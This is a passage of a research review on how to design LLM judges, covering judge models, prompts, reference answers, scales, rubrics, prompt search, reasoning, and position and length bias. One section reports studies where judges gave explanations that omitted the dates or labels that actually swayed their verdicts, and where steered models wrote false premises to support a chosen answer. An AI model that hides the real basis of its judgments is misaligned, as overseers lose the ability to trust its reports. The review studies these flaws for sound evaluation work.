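Changing the model affected grading more than changing the prompt. Two judges that differed only in their model disagreed on 36.5% of those 47 answers, compared with 17.5% for two judges that differed only in prompt detail. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model "the dominant source of variance" for ratings too, but the evidence for that is mixed. The model had the largest effect on whether a judge's ratings were too high or too low. On toxicity, however, changing the scale moved a judge's average rating by 0.19 points, more than the 0.15 points from changing the model.

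No model was best across all 12 combinations of prompt and scale. Five different models ranked first at least once on sentiment, and six did on toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. Comparing judge models under a single prompt therefore partly tests which model suits that prompt. Averaging the ratings of three different models brought them more than a third closer to the human ratings.

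Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, while Yamauchi and colleagues consider criteria essential. The tasks probably account for much of this disagreement. "Sentiment" means much the same to everyone, so a definition adds little. BiGGen-Bench has criteria written for each item, and a judge couldn't guess all of them from the request. Newer models may also need less help, but the two studies differ in both models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributes.

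### Reference answers

A reference answer can stop a judge from being misled by the answers it is judging. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could solve a maths problem on its own and still accept a wrong solution to it. They had it compare two weak chatbots' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the plain prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to reason through the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt contained a solution it had written separately. That solution added no outside knowledge, so it probably helped because GPT-4 had worked it out before the wrong answers could influence it.

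How a judge should use a reference is less obvious for open-ended requests, where many different answers can be good. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reference answers and gave them to 11 weaker models, which then judged pairs of answers from five datasets with human labels. The table shows how often the models picked the answer that people preferred.

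| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Older prompt with a reference and little guidance | 74.0% |
| New prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| New prompt: pick the answer more similar to the reference | 77.7% |
| New prompt: detailed instructions for using the reference | 79.1% |

Adding a reference answer to the older prompt raised accuracy by less than two points. The most accurate prompt tells the judge to treat the reference as an example of a successful answer, to check facts against it, and to discourage content that goes beyond it. This prompt scored 5.4 points higher than the new prompt without a reference.

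Weak judges gained the most. Compared with the older prompt, the best one raised Mistral 7B from 47.0% to 69.6% and Llama 3 8B from 60.1% to 77.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.2% to 85.9%. The weak models could probably get knowledge from GPT-4o's reference answer that the strong one already had. The benefit also depended on the dataset. On MT-Bench pairs, the best prompt scored 76.7%, but another older prompt reached 76.5% without a reference. A judge told to discourage content that isn't in the reference might penalise a good answer that takes a different approach.

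### The rating scale

The scale a judge uses can change its scores, even after they are converted to a common range. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, allowing fractions on all three so that only the range differed. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, also falls when one set of scores is consistently higher than the other. A model's toxicity scores on the three scales agreed at 0.95 on average, but its scores for MT-Bench answers agreed at only 0.74. On open-ended tasks, changing the scale can therefore alter which answers score well, and studies that use different scales may not be comparable.

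Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on every scale. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Li and colleagues therefore favour 0–5, but the best scale varied by benchmark. Agreement was highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for MT-Bench, although each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The lower overall agreement on 0–10 may not be due entirely to the models, since the students also agreed with one another least on that scale.

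Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales. Ratings from 0 to 1 with two decimals, or from 0 to 100, were off by an average of 0.44 points after conversion to the 1–7 scale, compared with 0.55 for ratings on their two seven-point scales. This is compatible with the case for 0–5, because Li and colleagues let judges use fractions. The result again depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three sentiment judges on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0–100.

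The −3 to 3 scale caused a much larger problem. Toxicity has no opposite, so a harmless sentence belongs at −3. A judge may instead give it a 0, the usual score for something neutral, which converts to a 4 on the 1–7 scale. Judges using −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average rating by as much as 0.93 points, but without the −3 to 3 scale the typical shift was 0.07. Longer prompts that explained each score reduced the error, which is the main reason detailed prompts appeared to help with toxicity.

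### Rubrics with several criteria

Judging prompts with long rubrics often ask for all the verdicts in one response, because this is cheaper than a separate call for each criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from Peking University and Tencent, compared the two methods on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. An 11% chance of a change on each of ten criteria would leave only about 30% of conversations unaffected, so the two figures are compatible. Random variation explains little of the difference between the methods, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

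Just reordering the criteria could also flip a verdict, even in a short rubric. On FLASK, a test with three skills scored from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B gave the same three scores in both orders in 41% of cases.

The researchers used the separate verdicts as their standard, but a criterion judged alone can still get the wrong verdict, so the experiment measures consistency and can't show which method agrees better with clinicians. Separate calls are still safer when someone will act on the individual verdicts, because irrelevant changes to the rest of the rubric can't affect them, though a rubric of ten criteria then needs ten calls. The researchers also tried training judges to make their combined verdicts match their separate ones. The share of answers with identical scores on every criterion rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B on scientific answers, but stayed at 36% for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench.

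The wording of a criterion can also predict the verdict without the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict the verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B from the text of each criterion alone. It did better than chance on HealthBench and on a set of research questions. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this doesn't prove that the judge neglected the answers. More answers will be polite than will name the right starting dose of a drug, so a person could make the same prediction without reading them.

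Bagaria and colleagues' other experiments are more worrying. In one, Mistral 7B wrote pairs of answers, one meant to meet a criterion and the other meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict flipped for only 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. Mistral 7B is a small model and may have caused some of these failures by writing faulty answers or reversals. The judge was small too. Bagaria and colleagues say that model capacity isn't the problem, but their results don't support that conclusion because they didn't test a stronger judge.

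### Automatic search for better prompts

A designer with some human labels can have a program search for a prompt that reproduces them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, introduced an early method called AutoCalibrate:

1. GPT-4 sees small samples of texts with human scores and drafts criteria that would explain the scores.
2. The program tries each draft on the labelled texts and keeps those that correlate best with the human scores.
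3. GPT-4 sees cases where the remaining drafts gave the wrong scores and revises them.
4. The program tests the revisions and keeps the best criteria.

AutoCalibrate raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.578 to 0.638 on NewsRoom, a set of news summaries, and from 0.493 to 0.529 on SummEval. The comparison prompt had no criteria, so these gains combine the benefit of having criteria with the benefit of searching for them. On SummEval, AutoCalibrate's correlation was only 0.015 higher than that of G-Eval, which uses handwritten definitions, although AutoCalibrate needs one score per summary and G-Eval needs 20.

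AutoCalibrate changes only the criteria. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, searched eight features of the prompt together:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Scale | 1–3, 1–5, 1–10, 1–50 or 1–100 |
| Human-scored examples | 0, 3, 5 or 10 |
| Criteria | none, written by people or written by the judge |
| Reference answer | none, written beforehand by the judge or written along with the score |
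| Explanation | none, before the score or after it |
| Evaluation steps written by the judge | yes or no |
| Qualities of a good answer to this particular request, listed by the judge | yes or no |
| Order of the task, rules and material to judge | six possible orders |

These options allow 12,960 combinations, too many to test one by one. The program starts with the MT-Bench prompt and changes each feature separately to estimate which options help. It then makes further changes to the best prompts so far, favouring promising options but sometimes testing ones it has rarely tried. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B as judges, the resulting prompts' correlation with human scores was on average 29.4% higher than the MT-Bench prompt's. That increase would raise a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.52. The search needs many labels. Wen and colleagues used half of each dataset to choose the prompt and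 kept the other half for testing.

Other methods extract criteria from preference labels. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used a model to list how preferred and rejected answers differed, then merged thousands of these differences into 20 general criteria. Some criteria separate many pairs of answers without predicting which one people prefer. For example, many answers differ in length, but the longer one may win only about half the time. Removing such criteria raised judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. *PReMISE* also compared six methods for producing rubrics, none of which did best on every measure. High agreement between judges didn't guarantee a good rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

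A program can also add worked examples without changing the instructions, though there is less evidence that this helps. Zheng and colleagues found that with three examples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers swapped positions in 77.5% of cases, up from 65.0%. They left the examples out of their main experiments because more consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate and the longer prompt cost four times as much. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding human-scored examples raised a judge's alignment with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test used only ten samples.

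A prompt tuned on past labels may do badly when the material changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied this with 500-message streams of customer service chats. Their judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, rated chatbot behaviour from 1 to 5, and a program periodically revised the prompt using human scores for the messages so far. The researchers tried five methods of revision:

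- GEPA has a model examine past errors and propose new prompts. It keeps prompts that do well on different kinds of cases, even if their average is lower.
- SIMBA adds either a rule or an example at each step.
- Rubric synthesis generates 12 new rubrics and keeps the best, unless the current one is better.
- The remaining two methods search for a good set of worked examples.

No method was best for both judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. Only two of the 23 configurations tested offered a balance of cost and error that no other configuration improved on with either judge. Both configurations used rubric synthesis, one of the cheaper methods.

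Kleinkop and colleagues then changed the mix of human scores abruptly partway through the stream. In one test, rubric synthesis had cut GPT-5.4-nano's error by 58% compared with the original prompt. Its error was 12% higher than the original prompt's right after the change, and 25% lower after further revisions. Every method they kept for this test eventually beat the original prompt, but most didn't regain their earlier advantage. Revising the prompt as soon as recent errors rose, instead of on a fixed schedule, reduced the average error for rubric synthesis from 0.53 to 0.47 points. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because they gave the program an accurate human score for every message immediately.

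### Which effects recur

The most consistent finding is that guidance helps when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. This explains why item-specific criteria matter on BiGGen-Bench and why definitions do little for sentiment. It also fits the larger gains for weaker judges. Removing both the criteria and the reference lowered the correlation by 0.295 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.179 for GPT-4o, and small models gained most from GPT-4o's references. Averaging several scores also helps fairly dependably, since it raised the correlation for both judges that Yamauchi and colleagues tested, under every version of the prompt.

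The best scale, judge model and search method depended on the task or on one another. A designer can't safely copy these choices from a published study and has to compare a few options on labelled examples from the intended task.

An ablation can show that a component matters, but not why. Criteria might help because the judge learns from them what the human raters were looking for, or because they make the model analyse the answer in more detail. In the second case, different criteria might work just as well. Replacing a component can help separate such explanations. Shi and colleagues did this with references. With the older prompt, accuracy was 72.3% without a reference, 73.3% with one the judge had written itself, and 74.0% with one from GPT-4o. At face value, more than half of this small gain required no outside knowledge. But each figure has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so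 the experiment can't establish how much of the gain did.

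## Does it help to make the judge explain or reason?

Many judging prompts ask for an explanation as well as a verdict. The explanation can influence the score only if it comes first, because otherwise the model has already written the score. In an early experiment, however, scores improved with both orders.

### Explaining a score already given

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested which details of G-Eval mattered. They had ChatGPT rate the news summaries in SummEval and the chatbot replies in Topical-Chat, a set of conversations with human ratings. They averaged 20 sampled ratings for each quality of each text. The table shows the Pearson correlations between these averages and human ratings, both for summary coherence alone and as a mean over the four qualities in each dataset.

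| Prompt | Coherence of summaries | Summaries, all qualities | Chatbot replies, all qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with G-Eval's evaluation steps | 0.450 | 0.386 | 0.430 |
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.347 | 0.442 |
| Free reply | 0.460 | 0.434 | 0.541 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.498 | 0.537 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.524 | 0.603 |

The evaluation steps helped with three qualities of summaries but lowered the correlation for fluency. They made little difference to most ratings of chatbot replies. Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

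Analysing each text before scoring it helped much more, which is easy to understand. The improvement in the row above is harder to explain, because ChatGPT wrote the score before the explanation, so the explanation could not have affected the score. The correlation for coherence still rose from 0.344 to 0.557. Only the prompt can have caused this, since nothing else came before the score.

Chiang and Lee suggest that asking ChatGPT for an explanation makes it favour ratings that are easy to explain, and that ratings close to human ones are easier to explain. This can't account for the result with free replies, because that prompt didn't ask for an explanation and ChatGPT mostly answered with a bare number, as it did when told to give only a score. The correlation for coherence still rose to 0.460, and that rise was more than half of the improvement. When ChatGPT rated chatbot responses, free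 replies did as well on average as a score followed by an explanation.

Much of the gain may therefore come from the wording of the request. The score-only prompt ends with the name of the quality and the words "score only", while the free-reply prompt asks how coherent the text is and states that 1 is the lowest score. A full question may make the task clearer to the model when it answers.

Asking for reasons may also change what kind of writing the model imitates. In its training text, scores followed by reasons probably came from careful reviewers more often than bare scores did.

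A third explanation is that some prompts produce more varied scores, which makes an average of 20 more informative. This probably doesn't explain the advantage of the two prompts that asked for an explanation or analysis. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3, which makes samples more alike, hardly affected their correlation, though it sharply reduced the correlation for G-Eval's score-only prompt.

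Further experiments could separate these accounts. Researchers could keep the full question and add or remove only the request for an explanation. They could also ask for a score followed by something irrelevant, such as a description of the article's topic. If that helped just as much, the need to justify the score couldn't be the reason. With an open model, they could read the probability of each score and see whether the request moves the mean towards human ratings or only spreads the probabilities out.

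Chiang and Lee tested only one model, from 2023, and the benefit of making the judge explain may depend on how much guidance the prompt already contains. Yamauchi and colleagues found that having GPT-4o write feedback made little difference once the prompt included criteria and a reference answer.

### How an explanation can discard information

In their study of the mean read-out, Wang and colleagues also tested judges with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. When judges scored answers and the researchers took the mean, prompts that didn't ask for an explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons.

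An explanation can hurt a judge's scoring. Suppose a judge could write either a favourable explanation of an answer, which leads to a score of 5, or a critical one, which leads to a 3.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a favourable explanation (score 5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a critical explanation (score 3) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean score over both explanations | 4.6 | 4.2 |
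| Score after the more likely explanation | 5 | 5 |

A judge that answers directly might divide its probability between 5 and 3 in the same proportions, and the mean read-out would then favour A. If the judge first writes the more likely explanation, both answers get a 5. The score now follows from the explanation, so almost all of the probability falls on 5 and the two means are nearly equal.

In symbols, the probability of score s over all possible explanations r is

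P(s) = Σ P(r) P(s | r)

When the judge writes one explanation r, its score comes from P(s | r) alone instead of this sum, so the score no longer reflects the judge's uncertainty about which explanation is right.

Wang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, the standard deviation of its score probabilities was 10.3% of the scale's range without an explanation and 3.9% with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing the explanation raised accuracy by 6.6 points with the mean score and by 2.6 points with the most likely score. The mean should gain more because it uses the whole distribution. But the gain with the most likely score suggests that the narrower spread isn't the only problem, and a weak model's short explanation may also lead it to the wrong score. GPT-4o's accuracy with the mean hardly changed (87.4% with an explanation and 88.0%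 without).

These results conflict less with Chiang and Lee's than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues computed the mean after a single explanation, while Chiang and Lee averaged the scores from 20 separate replies. Sampling several explanations restores some of the uncertainty in the score that a single explanation removes. In the example, a large enough sample would bring the averages back to about 4.6 and 4.2, but the judge would have to write all those explanations.

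The results were different when the judge had to name the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Small models then did much worse without an explanation. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for evaluation, picked the human favourite on MT-Bench 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one. GPT-4o did slightly better with an explanation on MT-Bench and slightly worse on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues think comparing two answers is harder for a model, so a small one needs the intermediate steps. The small model needed them much less when it scored both answers in the same prompt.

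### Where longer reasoning helps

The explanations in those experiments were short. Newer reasoning models are trained to reason at length before answering, usually on problems with checkable solutions. Some let the user turn this reasoning off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They also tested the non-reasoning mode with a rubric or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

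| Type of task | No reasoning | No reasoning, with rubric | No reasoning, with reference | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Maths and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used about 1.8 times as much computation. Giving the judge seven worked examples produced less than half that gain and used about eight times as much computation. Combining several verdicts from the non-reasoning mode raised average accuracy by only about one point, so failing to use information in its probabilities probably hadn't lowered its accuracy much.

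**Maths and code** judgments benefit most from reasoning. Checking a solution takes several steps, and a model that must answer at once can't write them down. A reference answer removes some of these steps, which probably explains why it closed almost half of the gap. When the prompt already contains the correct answer, extra reasoning may not help, as in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's grading task.

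Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same pattern with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The gains were largest, relative to the extra computation, in maths and coding. From individual cases, they concluded that reasoning helps when a judge has to verify something and is redundant when the better answer is obvious. It can also do harm by introducing considerations irrelevant to the request.

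In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reasoning did little to improve accuracy on **safety and knowledge**, and sometimes lowered it. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Safety verdicts depend on a policy, such as whether a polite refusal is better than a partial answer, and the judge can't work out someone else's policy from the two answers. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, a rubric that spelled out the policy raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety by 11 points, while reasoning raised it by 3.5.

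**Checking whether an answer follows instructions** also seems to be more accurate when the judge writes a rationale first. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, had judges decide whether answers met individual criteria, with or without a rationale. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the answer meets and on criteria it doesn't. When the judge saw one criterion at a time, a rationale raised this from 75.5% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 69.0% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. The gains were similar when the judge checked all the criteria together. GPT-4.1 gained 13 points on instructions that list several constraints, but only 2.5 on those with conditions or sequences of steps.

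These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the labels treated as correct came from models. For the hardest cases, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the rationales of other judges and jointly decided the label. A judge that reasons in a similar way could match their labels even when those labels are wrong. Two people who checked 160 labels agreed with 85% of them.

Reasoning may also make different judges' scores more similar. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 check one model's answers against a set of criteria. The judges' scores for that model ranged from 55% to 80% when they checked all the criteria at once without a rationale, and from 62% to 74% when they checked the criteria separately and wrote rationales. This comparison changes two things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales.

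A single judge can become less consistent when asked to reason, however. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested prompts for judging answers to language-teaching tasks. Plain pass/fail prompts gave more consistent verdicts on repeated runs than prompts that asked for reasoning. They chose a plain prompt for the final benchmark, and its verdicts reached a kappa of 0.746 with the majority verdict of teachers and other practitioners. The reasoning prompts also contained worked examples, so reasoning may not have caused the difference in consistency.

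Because the benefit of reasoning depends so much on the task, Zhang and colleagues trained a small program, called a router, to choose when a judge should reason. It maximises the share of correct verdicts while keeping average cost within a budget. Training gives extra weight to cases where the router's current choices do badly or cost a lot, so a change in the mix of requests is less likely to sharply reduce its accuracy or exceed the budget.

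### Training a judge to reason

Reasoning models mostly learn by solving problems, and judging is a somewhat different skill. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models specifically to reason about verdicts, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward.

The method needs pairs of answers where one is known to be better. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a model slightly altered each request and answered the altered version, and this fluent answer to the wrong question served as the worse one. The judge then wrote its reasoning and a verdict for each pair several times. Correct verdicts received a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and training reinforced attempts that scored above the average for that pair.

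The table compares the larger J1 model with the Llama model it started from, a version of that model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and R1 itself, which is much larger. PPE Preference contains human votes from Chatbot Arena. PPE Correctness contains answers to questions with checkable solutions. On JudgeBench, a judge had to be right in both orders of the two answers.

| Judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
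|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9% | 65.7% | 48.6% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning | 66.1% | 71.1% | 46.0% |
| J1 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% | 68.9% |

Training a 70B model to reason made it better at finding the correct answer but almost no better at predicting which answer people would prefer. Even R1 was only two points better than the original Llama at predicting preferences. The results on MT-Bench were similar, with better models agreeing with human votes hardly more often. The smaller J1 model gained four points on preferences, but it started from a much lower level.

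General training in reasoning also wasn't enough on JudgeBench. The Llama trained on R1's reasoning did slightly worse than the original, while J1 gained 11 points. J1's training changed how it reasons and also gave it practice at judging, so these comparisons don't show how much each helped.

Whitehouse and colleagues report that the trained judge usually writes about 500 tokens per pair of answers. It lists criteria, works out its own reference answer, compares both answers with it and checks them again. People had previously written similar steps into judging prompts by hand. This judge produced them when given a simple instruction to think, although the reward depended only on the verdict.

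### Whether the stated reasons explain the verdict

This kind of training rewards only the verdict, so the reasoning doesn't have to describe what led to it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the factors that produced the verdict. They can test this by changing an irrelevant detail in the prompt and, if the verdict changes, checking whether the explanation mentions that detail.

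Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, added made-up dates to pairs of answers to factual questions. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, but in only 42 when the dates were swapped. None of its explanations mentioned the date, and they referred instead to qualities such as clarity and completeness. A recent date can be a sensible reason to prefer an answer to a factual question, but an honest explanation would have included it. Labels that attributed an answer to an expert, a person or a language model also shifted verdicts without appearing in the explanations.

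*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by an overlapping team, found some exceptions. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B did so in 46%. Four other judges never mentioned it. On creative writing, Qwen mentioned the date in only 5% of its explanations, even though swapping the labels affected its choices nearly as much as on factual questions (29 points, compared with 32). A designer who tests a judge's explanations on one kind of task therefore can't assume they will disclose as much on another.

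In both studies, the judge had to give its verdict before its reason. An explanation written after the verdict can't have caused it, so the results mainly show that such explanations are unreliable evidence of what did. Reasoning written before the verdict could affect it.

Making the judge explain or reason doesn't always help. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which studied question answering rather than judging, reports that a simple classifier could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed those activations towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes wrote false premises to support it, or reached a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises.

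But reasoning raises the judge's accuracy by 19 points on maths and code, so the written steps must change many verdicts there. Where reasoning makes little or no difference to accuracy, as on easy chat, accuracy gives no comparable evidence that the reasons influenced the verdict. Even reasoning that affects a verdict can leave out something else that affected it, such as a label.

One proposed remedy is to make the judge collect evidence before it forms a preference. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare two summaries. Each model first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each note with quotations. It then had to score the summaries from those notes alone and derive its verdict from the scores.

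For most tests, the researchers used two summaries that paraphrased each other, so neither deserved to win. They falsely labelled which summary came from a language model, collected a verdict, and then revealed the true labels. Judges that had given a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that had collected evidence first.

Telling the judges to evaluate the same four criteria without fixing the evidence first hardly helped (76% to 82%). It also made them more likely than direct judges to favour a summary with padding or a more confident tone. The printed prompt for this version lists the verdict before the explanation, so the result may reflect the effect of naming criteria more than the effect of reasoning.

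The evidence-first judges also had an advantage because they declared so many ties, which left them few opportunities to switch sides. With no labels, they called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while the direct judges almost never did. Ties were the right verdict for these pairs, but a judge in normal use must also identify the better summary when there is one.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly under false labels even when the verdict stayed the same. The average change was between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to interpret because two unrelated texts would normally score around 0.5 on that measure. The effect of false labels on the verdicts is stronger evidence. Requiring quotations also lets a reader look up the quoted passage and check whether it supports the criticism, even without knowing what really decided the verdict.

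## When does a judge respond to the wrong features?

A judge's explanation often leaves out what influenced its verdict, so researchers test for bias by altering a surface cue and checking whether the verdict changes. A surface cue is a feature, such as order, length or formatting, that can influence a verdict without bearing on quality. Order is easy to test because swapping two answers doesn't change either one. Length and style are harder because a longer answer may really contain more. A judge's preference for its own writing is harder still to establish because a strong model's answers may actually be better.

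### The order of the answers

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Judges then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% of the pairs and an early version of Claude on only 24%. Claude's bias came partly from favouring the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, the share of pairs on which Claude favoured whichever answer came first fell from 75% to 11%.

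This test was hard, since even a person might have struggled to choose between some of the answers. GPT-4 did much better when one answer clearly followed the user's instruction and the other didn't. On 100 such pairs, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict 97% of the time, whichever answer came first.

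Norman and colleagues repeated the swap test in 2026 with newer judges. They also ran each unchanged prompt three to five times and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the runs agreed. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge | Agreement between repeated runs, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed after a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed after a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
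| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |

Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when rerun on the same prompt, but its verdict changed on nearly a fifth of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A judge that always picked the first answer would likewise be consistent across reruns, yet it would prefer a different answer after every swap. Rerunning a prompt keeps the answers in the same order, so it can reveal random variation but not the effect of order.

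Norman and colleagues also scored each judge's position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to one position. The scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The high scores are hard to reconcile with the table. Leaving ties aside, when a pair is judged in both orders, a consistent verdict gives each position one win, and a reversed verdict gives one position both. If Qwen reversed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs and always favoured the same position, that position would win about 59.5% of the time, for a score of 0.095. The published score is about twice that. The treatment of ties may explain the difference, but the share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret.

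Most judges changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench, where it is hard to tell which answer is correct, than on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which identify the correct answer on JudgeBench more than 95% of the time, changed theirs less often there. Position therefore seems to act largely as a tiebreaker when a judge can't tell the answers apart. This doesn't explain why a judge favors one position over the other. Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the models' left-to-right processing, but tested neither idea. Left-to-right processing means that a model processes the second answer with the first in context, but not the reverse.

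Whatever the cause, a designer can cancel most of the effect by running each comparison in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did. Putting the answers in random order takes half as many comparisons and works on average over many questions, though any single verdict may still be wrong.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders removes the unfair advantage of position, but it doesn't make the judge better at identifying the better answer. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 reread its reasoning from both orders and settle any contradiction. Its consistency was 97.5%, compared with 91.8% for a simpler prompt with the same rules, but its accuracy was no better (83.0% against 83.7%). When token probabilities are available, averaging them over both orders keeps some information that the verdicts alone would lose. If a judge gives an answer a 90% chance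 of winning when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the two verdicts contradict each other, but the average of 65% still favours that answer.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 9%, or two of the 23.

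Length still affected GPT-4's judgments, even though it resisted obvious repetition. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its own normal answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the win rate rose to 64.3%.

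They then estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Their method is a logistic regression, which adds up several influences on a comparison and converts the total into a probability:

P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns 0 into 50%, positive totals into higher probabilities and negative totals into lower ones. The three terms are:

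- The **model term**, θ_m − θ_b, is the general advantage of one model over the other.
- The **length term** is φ · tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s). Here s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one.
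- The **instruction term**, (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x, allows for the fact that some instructions are harder than others for the baseline.

After fitting these terms to the judge's past verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the total is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives a win rate of 59%. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%, so the model appears to beat the baseline only because its answers are longer.

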